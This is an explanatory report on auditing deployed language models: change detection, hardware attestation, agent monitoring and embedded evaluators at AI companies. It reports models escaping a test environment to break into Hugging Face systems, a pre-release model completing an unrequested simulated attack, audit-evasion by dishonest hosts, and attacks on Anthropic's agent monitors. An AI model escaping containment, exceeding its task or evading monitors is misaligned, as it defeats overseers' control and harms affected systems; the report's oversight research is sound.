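Testing a model once does not reveal a change made the following week. An auditor who ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day would expect about 18 false alarms a year from a model that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with a running tally of evidence, designed to let an auditor check it at any time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Continuous monitoring can also be expensive, since it can take thousands of requests.

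Some services also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. These numbers contain more information than the answer itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each one model as offered by one company. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights, and none across 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked providers about some of the changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said that it made changes regularly. Nobody confirmed what had changed. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI services, supplied log probabilities.

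*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using border inputs, which are prompts for which the model rates two possible first tokens almost equally. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always picks its top-rated token. But if two tokens are tied, tiny variations in calculation make it pick sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model picks the same token every time.

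To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. She then sends each of five border inputs 50 times to establish a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses will agree by chance one time in four, so checking a single prompt would cause too many false alarms. If the prompts are independent, all five will show this agreement by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

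The researchers tested the method on nine small open models that they had altered by known amounts. They scored it by how often it rated an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. It scored 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best competing method that used only answers scored 0.61 at that cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The researchers' method scored 0.87 even when the alteration was a single step of retraining.

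There is less evidence from commercial services. The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI disclosed one of them in its changelog. On January 29, 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. An auditor who detects a change therefore still has to check whether it was disclosed. The team had no direct confirmation of the other seven. It had also chosen cheap endpoints, so the results may not apply to the most capable models. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

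The most recent results come from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a way to detect resellers substituting one model for another. The researchers used 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They asked five simple questions 50 times each, such as which number or colour to pick from a list. Models differ in how often they pick each item, so the pattern of choices can help identify the model. The auditor compares this pattern with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted source, usually the developer's own API. For the four models the researchers studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

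That accuracy figure is an average over 15 substitutes and one honest service, so false alarms barely affect it. If the test wrongly flagged the honest service 5% of the time, the average would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. The design also assumes that the developer's API is trustworthy. An auditor who wanted to check the developer itself would have to use answers she had saved earlier.

### What answers do not reveal

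These tests can indicate that something has changed, but often can't identify what. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different underlying model 78% of the time and a small change in the randomness setting only 8% of the time. But the test also flagged 61% of cases when the same model reasoned for longer or shorter. Miao and colleagues point out that a hidden prompt, a search tool or a different model could all produce the same warning.

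Rare behaviour is harder to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000, an auditor who sends 250 similar requests has only about a 2.5% chance of seeing it, and would need to send about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A sensitive test might still detect that the model had been retrained, since retraining tends to affect answers to unrelated questions, but it would not identify the dangerous behaviour. If the developer changed only a filter on biology questions, the test could miss the change, because the model could respond as before to unrelated prompts, such as requests to pick a colour or complete random text.

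Auditors can miss a change that affects only some requests or users because their tests may not sample the affected ones. Chauvin and colleagues cite bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A developer can also treat accounts differently on purpose, as OpenAI does when it applies stricter cyber limits to accounts it rates as higher-risk. If a change reached a random 1% of accounts, an auditor would need about 300 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected account. If the developer selected accounts by customer type or past behaviour, even a large sample of ordinary accounts might include none that were affected.

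A dishonest provider could also recognise the audit. Hourly requests containing only the letter "x" are easy to spot, and Cai and colleagues describe how a host could send known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors can keep their prompts secret, change them often and mix them with ordinary traffic, but this raises the cost and makes results harder to compare over time.

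When an evaluator tests a model, it could repair part of the chain of custody by saving a large set of the model's answers as a baseline for later auditors. A match would suggest that customers were still getting much the same system, at least for the prompts and accounts tested. It would not rule out hidden behaviour or special settings for other accounts, which is partly why Cai and colleagues look to proof from secure hardware instead.

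## Proving which system is running

Attestation lets a user check the software on a server before sending it anything, instead of looking for changes in its answers afterwards. Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The server's operator can still turn the server off, but should not be able to look inside the TEE or replace the software running there.

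### How attestation works

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI assistant that an auditor has tested. The server starts a trusted execution environment (TEE) and loads the assistant's software into it. As each component loads, the processor hashes it and adds the result to a running total called the measurement. The software in the TEE then creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private key in protected memory. The processor creates a short report containing the measurement, the public key and a random number that the hospital has just sent. It signs the report with a key that traces back to a secret the manufacturer built into the chip.

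The hospital's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the value the auditor approved. If both checks pass, it uses the public key in the report to encrypt its question.

The random number stops the server from reusing an old report. The public key stops the host from showing a report from a correctly set up machine and sending the hospital's questions to another one, because only the TEE that produced the report can decrypt those questions.

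### A changed system prompt

In a toy version of the audited assistant, the weights have a hash of 9 and the server program has a hash of 20. The system prompt is the single word DENY, which has a hash of 15, as in the earlier signing example. To add a component, the processor doubles the running total, adds the component's hash and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The total starts at 0 and becomes 9, then 5, then 25, so the auditor approves 25.

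After the audit, the developer changes the prompt to ALLOW, which has a hash of 30. The total now ends at 7, so the hospital's computer does not connect.

But if the server program fetches the prompt from a database after it starts, the processor measures only the weights and the program, so the total is 5 both before and after the prompt changes. The signature is valid and the measurement matches the approved value, even though the hospital is using an assistant that nobody audited.

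A developer might instead write the server program so that it accepts only prompts signed with the developer's key. The measurement would then cover that rule but not the prompt. Outsiders would know that someone with the key had approved the prompt, but not what it was.

Measuring the prompt makes frequent edits awkward because each edit needs a new approved value. If Claude Code's prompt had been measured, Anthropic's short-lived word limit would have needed one, and a customer who accepted only audited values would have had to wait for the auditor. Developers must also choose whether to measure filters, routing rules and account-specific settings.

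### Adding a public log

The hospital also needs a trustworthy source for the approved value. If customers accepted only values that appear in a public transparency log, the developer would have trouble secretly giving one customer a weakened version of the system.

One way to build such a log is to give each entry a hash that also depends on the entry before it:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

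Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $c_{i-1}$ is the previous hash, the two bars join them, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone alters or removes an old entry, every later hash changes, so anyone who saved a recent hash can notice. Large logs usually store the hashes in a tree, which lets a user check one entry among a million with about 20 hashes.

The log's operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so users need to compare what they see or rely on witnesses like those in CHAINIAC. A measurement in the log is only a fingerprint of the software, so someone has to get a copy of the software and examine it to find out what it does.

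### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation and a public log in Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests from its AI features that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 account of the design, explains that a user's device first receives a list of a small subset of the available servers. The device encrypts the request only for servers that have valid certificates and whose measurements match a release in the log. Load balancers and other machines along the way don't have the keys to read the request.

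Apple also removed the usual ways for staff to change a server while it is running. PCC servers have no debugging mode and no remote shell, which would let an engineer type commands from elsewhere. They run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add to that code after it loads. Even during an outage, engineers would therefore have to fix the code through a new release, which would appear in the log.

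PCC is also meant to prevent anyone from singling out a user. Each request carries a single-use credential that does not identify the sender, and the request passes through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address. Apple would find it hard to give one person a special version if it didn't know whose request it was handling. Tests of a model's answers can miss a change made only for selected accounts.

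Apple adds the measurements of every production release to the log and promises to publish the software within 90 days or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. Outsiders can see that a new release exists, but may wait up to 90 days to examine software that phones are already using.

Researchers get the compiled programs, but Apple publishes source code only for some of the parts that matter most to security. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading releases and running them on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple pays up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider. These measures help researchers check the privacy promises PCC is meant to keep, but they reveal little about whether the model gives sound medical advice or refuses dangerous requests.

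In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, where it uses NVIDIA's graphics chips (GPUs), while continuing to run it on Apple's own servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation has to start from at least two roots of trust (built-in sources of signed evidence) from independent vendors. Google and Apple also developed open-source software for the host machines, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026).

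Apple still decides which PCC software its devices will accept. Attestation makes it harder for Apple to change the service secretly, but Apple can openly release a new version without anyone else's approval.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, which runs Gemini models on Google's chips for Pixel phone users. Like PCC, it uses relays run by other companies to hide where requests come from. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Google checks its intermediary servers by attestation before a phone connects to them. In Apple's design, the user's own device compares the server with a public log.

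For the first release, Google cited an outside auditor's review of the design and planned further transparency and attestation for later. Ten consultants from NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days on the review. The components they examined included the attestation system, the relay and T-Log. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they found three problems with the attestation system. They also found that the timing of traffic through the relay could reveal a user's identity under certain conditions. Google considered this a low risk because so many people use the service at once.

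The review found problems that a user's phone could not have detected by comparing hashes. But it took place between April and September 2025, and users have no simple way to repeat it after each update.

| Service | Evidence for outsiders | Who can examine the system | What remains closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's chips | Public log of software measurements | Anyone, using the published software | Much of the source code; new releases for up to 90 days |
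| PCC on Google Cloud | The same commitments, plus open-source host software | Anyone, once Apple publishes the software; researchers in its bounty programme can also use live servers | Data centre regions and total capacity, according to InfoQ (2026) |
| Private AI Compute | Public summary of NCC Group's review | NCC Group, for the parts in its review | Further verification, which Google left to its roadmap |

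### Connecting an audit to the served model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to check that they are getting the model an auditor tested. It does not require the developer to show the auditor its weights, or the auditor to show the developer its test questions. Both first check a report from a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer then sends the TEE the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends it the encrypted questions and scoring program.

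The TEE runs the test and releases only an overall score. It signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the weights, questions and scoring program, and publishes the statement in a log. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE gets this statement from the log, hashes the weights and stops if the result doesn't match the hash in the statement. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. With this system, outsiders could have identified which version of GPT-5 produced OpenAI's published safety scores.

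The design also has an option that weakens this link. A TEE can compress a model and certify that the smaller version came from the larger one, so the developer can have the smaller version audited and serve the larger one to users. Schnabl and colleagues call the audit of the smaller model a valid approximation, but their own results give reason to doubt this. The compressed model in the TEE answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The two setups also differed in how much text the model could handle at once, which may account for some of the gap.

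The prototype used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), a small model by current standards. The researchers sent it 500 prompts for each of three tests.

| | Ordinary processor with TEE | Ordinary processor without TEE | GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The TEE reduced speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which more than doubled the cost. Most of the slowdown relative to the GPU came from using an ordinary processor. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and eight minutes on the GPU. The paper's headline cost ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without a TEE, and adding the TEE raises the ratio to about 48. The researchers expect that a GPU with its own protected mode could reduce the overhead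 to about five times.

### Recording what an agent does

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system built to give regulators a record of what an AI agent does with its tools after an audit, which an audit score does not provide. The system is intended for regulatory sandboxes, which under the EU's AI Act are controlled settings where companies can test AI systems before release.

In KNOX, one model reads the user's request and plans each tool call. A second model carries out the plan, and a monitor blocks any call that does not exactly match the plan. Both models and the monitor run inside TEEs. The monitor records every allowed or blocked action in a chain of hashes, much like the log described above. The processor signs a summary of the whole record, so a regulator can later detect missing or altered entries.

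The researchers tested KNOX with 40 simulated applications, such as email and shopping services, and three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. In a separate test of 100 forbidden requests to the operating system, the monitor alone stopped 74. Filters in the operating system stopped the other 26, which came from inside a tool, where the monitor could not inspect them.

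Checks against privacy law were less reliable because another AI model had to judge whether each disclosure was legal. The checks blocked 82% to 100% of illegal disclosures, depending on which model carried out the task, and allowed 90% to 96% of legal ones.

KNOX added less than 1% to running time, not counting the one-time hashing of the weights at the start or the overhead of running the models in a TEE. Duddu and colleagues estimate that overhead at less than 7%, based on earlier benchmarks.

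KNOX has a gap like the one in the hospital example. The operating-system filters change with each task, but the processor measures the system at startup. The signed report therefore doesn't directly show whether KNOX installed the right filters. The researchers suggest adding the filters to the measurement.

### Hashing very large models

A system that measures weights has to hash the whole file. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that this can take an ordinary processor several minutes for 100 GB. The server then copies the weights to a GPU, and an attacker might be able to change them after the check but before the model runs.

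One proposal is to hash the weights on the GPU, which would reportedly cut the check on a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The case for this speedup rests largely on how quickly GPUs can read their own memory, up to 3,000 GB per second. But the connection that brings the weights to the GPU carries only about 32 GB per second, so copying 100 GB takes at least three seconds. The claimed speed is better treated as a target than as a measured result.

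Spoczynski and Melara's system also hashes the weights in sections and combines the results in a tree. After a small change, it needs to recalculate only the hashes of the affected sections and those above them in the tree. However, it cannot yet give outsiders hardware-backed proof that the check took place. Spoczynski and Melara are waiting for Intel's TDX Connect to make this possible by extending the TEE on an Intel processor to the GPU.

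### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chipmaker. The developer would first publish a commitment to the model's weights, a hash-like value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the developer would send a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer from the user's prompt. The proof would cover the system prompt only if the developer included it in the calculation.

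Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Language models spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a host claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

A checker can choose two random numbers, such as 1 and 2, write them as a column, and multiply both sides by that column. Multiplying (1, 2) by the second matrix gives (17, 23), and multiplying that by the first gives (63, 143). The claimed answer also turns (1, 2) into (63, 143), so it passes. If the host had written 23 instead of 22, the claimed answer would have given (65, 143) and failed. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes about a billion multiplications, while this check takes about three million. A wrong answer could pass by luck, but the checker can repeat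 the test with new random numbers to make that less likely.

In this example, the checker has to see the matrices. A zero-knowledge proof also has to hide them, and creating one takes far more work than running the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower. If it took 1,000 times as long, proving a two-second answer would take more than half an hour.

An auditor could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of the host's answers. The host would first have to commit to all its answers, so that it could not change them after learning which ones the auditor had picked. If the host had used the wrong model for 10% of its answers, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, though occasional cheating would still be hard to catch.

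### What users still have to trust

Attestation moves trust from the server's operator to the maker of its processor. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could create valid reports for software that was never running. In the prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon supplied both the protected hardware and the cloud service. Apple has even more control over its original PCC system. It designs the chips, writes the server software, runs the servers and writes the phone software that checks them. An outside observer monitors how Apple prepares its servers. On Google Cloud, the requirement for independent roots of trust reduces dependence on any one manufacturer.

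Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result harder to produce, but it also puts copies of the confidential weights in more places. If each of three kinds of TEE has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker can falsify all three results is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one leaks the weights is about 14%.

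Users also have to trust the software being measured. Attestation can confirm that a server is running the approved program even if that program secretly copies every prompt. Researchers can look for such code in the software Apple publishes. They can't read a model's weights in the same way, so if the auditor missed a hidden behaviour, an exact copy of the audited model would still have it.

Researchers have recently shown that physical attacks can extract secrets from protected processors, and KNOX's guarantees do not cover such attacks. Apple tries to make these attacks harder by taking detailed images of server components and fitting a tamper switch. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

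### What works at frontier scale

Apple's expansion to Google Cloud is the best sign so far that companies can offer attestation in a large AI service that runs on GPUs. Apple says the system can operate at global scale, but it planned to phase in the full protections during a preview in summer 2026. The companies have not disclosed the system's capacity.

The same approach is harder to apply to the largest models, which run across many GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 chip did not support several GPUs working together. Their prototype and KNOX used much smaller models, and neither showed that a developer could link every answer from a frontier model to an audit at an acceptable cost. Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use.

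A frontier developer's attestation would also have to cover its control layer. If it covered only the main model's weights, a customer could not tell which filter was active or whether another model had answered. The developer would need to measure each of these parts and publish new values whenever it changed one.

Under Apple's privacy rules, such a developer also could not investigate misuse by looking back through earlier requests, because PCC deletes a user's data after answering and prevents staff from reading it. The developer could run a monitor inside the TEE, as KNOX does, but would have to decide in advance which records the monitor could release.

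In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected that minimal tools for checking whether a deployed model is the one that was evaluated would soon be available, but they thought most of the verification methods they studied needed years of development. They suggested that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

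## Auditors' access to safeguards and monitoring

Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI models, have had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They can examine filters and monitors far more closely than someone who can only compare a model's answers. But they depend on Anthropic for that access, and the reported terms do not let them change the safeguards they examine.

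### Four grades of access

Suppose an auditor wants to know how well a filter blocks dangerous biology questions. The developer's documents describe what the filter should block and how often it failed in the company's tests. The auditor can query the live system to see what the filter blocks now, at least for the accounts and questions she tries. Testing a copy of the model without the filter would show what the model could do if the filter failed. To repair a faulty filter herself, she would need permission to change the live system.

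| Grade of access | Example | Who gave permission |
|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic |
| Querying the live system | METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitors, March 2026 | Anthropic |
| Testing a copy with altered safeguards | UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra, reported in September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Changing the production system | None among the arrangements described here | Nobody |

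In the first three rows the developer agreed voluntarily. Unless a contract says otherwise, it can withdraw its permission or refuse the next request.

To review Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic based a later report partly on an internal survey of model use and on monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR (2026) saw some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement of whether the evidence supports Anthropic's claims.

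Auditors with access to a live system can find faults that the documents do not mention. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the monitors that watch AI agents inside Anthropic. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, one of which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Ordinary customers can also query a live model, but they cannot see the monitors behind it.

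OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying ability rather than how the public version behaves. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on such a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested.

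OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had "granted" the UK institute and its US counterpart early access to an older model, o3. "Granted" is accurate because UK law does not require developers to provide models for testing. Testing an altered copy also carries its own risks. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the intended boundaries of the test.

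### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside an AI company is comparable to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues say the evaluator would ideally have access similar to that of staff who assess similar risks, or of a senior alignment researcher, who studies whether models behave as intended. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. A model can cause harm while the developer uses it internally before release, and the danger may depend as much on the company's controls as on the model.

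OpenAI had such an incident in July 2026, when models it was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site, which grew to six after OpenAI invited them back twice. They could not query the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. Because there was so much material, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

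On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies have since agreed to quite different terms.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. METR has the highest level. Its publication rights are similar to those at the middle level, and it has roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are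 off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will try to share details when enough is at stake.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to give it, and the final report will list what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can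 send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
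| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and transcripts, including a model's raw reasoning | One report, but nothing on internal-only models |

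METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still had no agreed scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

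The arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include information about how test results affect release decisions.

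Transluce's published terms give it no power to block or alter a release, and the reported terms for the other evaluators at both companies mention no such power. An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault can tell the developer's executives, appeal to a board committee where the terms allow it, and publish whatever remains after redaction. Goodfire comes closest to changing a system. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix unwanted behaviour during training, but OpenAI's researchers will decide which improvements to make. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

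### Who chooses the auditors

Evaluators who want AI companies to invite them back have a reason to avoid offending them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. He did not say that METR had softened a finding, but readers of an audit cannot easily tell whether the auditors left something out to protect a future contract.

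Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve each member of the team. Anthropic's first named evaluator, the AI business Faculty, has much closer ties to Anthropic. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will also pay for the work directly. According to Clubic, Anthropic itself requires evaluators to be financially independent, and Faculty does not seem to meet that requirement. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

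A company's control over assessors' conversations with its staff may matter as much as money. Apollo's team can hold substantive discussions only with OpenAI employees the company has approved, and must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches them. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

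Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from telling an evaluator about a weak monitor.

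Gary McGraw, a security researcher who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, rejects embedded evaluators. He compared using them to expecting cult members to report objectively on their cult, according to The Indian Express (2026). He wants regulators to force companies to disclose their architecture, training data and testing methods instead. Mandatory disclosure would inform critics whom no company would invite, and it would cover the architecture that Anthropic withholds even from METR. But it would not have replaced METR's test of Anthropic's monitors, which found faults that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have disclosed. Publishing a filter's full details could also help people defeat it. McGraw's objection is a stronger argument against letting companies choose their evaluators than against embedding evaluators at all.

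Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners stationed inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that regulators place those examiners, not the banks. US law also bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work at a bank for a year after supervising it. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar cooling-off periods for AI evaluators, mainly to keep trade secrets from competitors.

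A panel appointed by California's governor proposed a more direct remedy on November 18, 2026. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies. If it did, an auditor who criticised one developer could still get work at the next. But auditors would then depend on state officials, and an official who disliked a finding might assign the next job to someone else. Published rules for assignment, or a random draw among qualified auditors, would reduce that risk. There may be few auditors to choose from, since Charnock and colleagues note that only a small number of organisations can do this work.

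### Legal rights of access

An auditor with a legal right of access does not need the developer's permission. Most current measures that mention AI auditors address who may audit or require the developer to hire an auditor, but leave the extent of access for later.

| Measure | What it provides | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission can evaluate a model and demand access to it | In force; usable since August 2, 2026 |
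| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must have independent evaluators test their models | Voluntary to sign |
| California SB 813 | A framework for independent verification organisations | Signed; implementation to come |
| California AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors and standards for their conduct | Signed; implementation to come |
| California's November recommendations | Licensing, possible state assignment and compulsory independent testing | Proposed |
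| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | Legislated in 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies agree to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

Article 92 of the AI Act is the strongest of these. It covers general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. The Commission may evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, which could affect the EU widely. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation or do so itself, and it may request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

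This covers reading code and querying a model, and "other technical means" could plausibly include a copy with its safeguards turned off. But the article provides for access to the model, so a developer might argue that it doesn't cover a filter or monitor running beside the weights. The article also doesn't let the Commission's experts edit anything. If they find a serious systemic risk, the Commission can use Article 93 to ask the developer to reduce it, or to restrict or withdraw the model, but the developer's engineers would still make the change.

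California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 adds a registry of auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the governor has ordered state agencies to speed up both. His office's summary of the two laws covers who auditors are and how they should behave, but mentions no right to enter a developer's systems. The November recommendations would go further by requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, and giving the state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. Legislators could introduce bills on these from December 7.

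Under Illinois law, large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An independent auditor checks each year whether they have complied with that section of the law. A company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework, unless the auditor also had the authority to judge the framework itself.

At the White House on September 29, executives of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI said its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, in a statement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is easier to meet than Altman's promise, because a company can have an independent auditor without giving that auditor the access an employee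 has.

### Should auditors be able to change safeguards?

None of these laws or agreements lets an auditor repair a filter. The case for giving auditors that power depends on five premises:

1. A safeguard can fail in production without the developer noticing.
2. An auditor with inside access can find some of these failures.
3. The developer may not repair them fast enough.
4. Publishing the finding would not protect people in the meantime.
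5. The auditor can make a change that prevents more harm than it causes.

There is good evidence for the first two claims. Anthropic has reported cyber incidents in its own testing that initially went undetected, and METR needed only three weeks and one person to find new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors. The claim that developers will be slow to repair faults has less support, because Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within three weeks in June 2026, and xAI quickly removed Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources. But export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its model, and users had complained about Grok in public. Developers are under less pressure to fix a fault that only an auditor knows about. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt and report on their progress, which would show how quickly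 they act on such findings.

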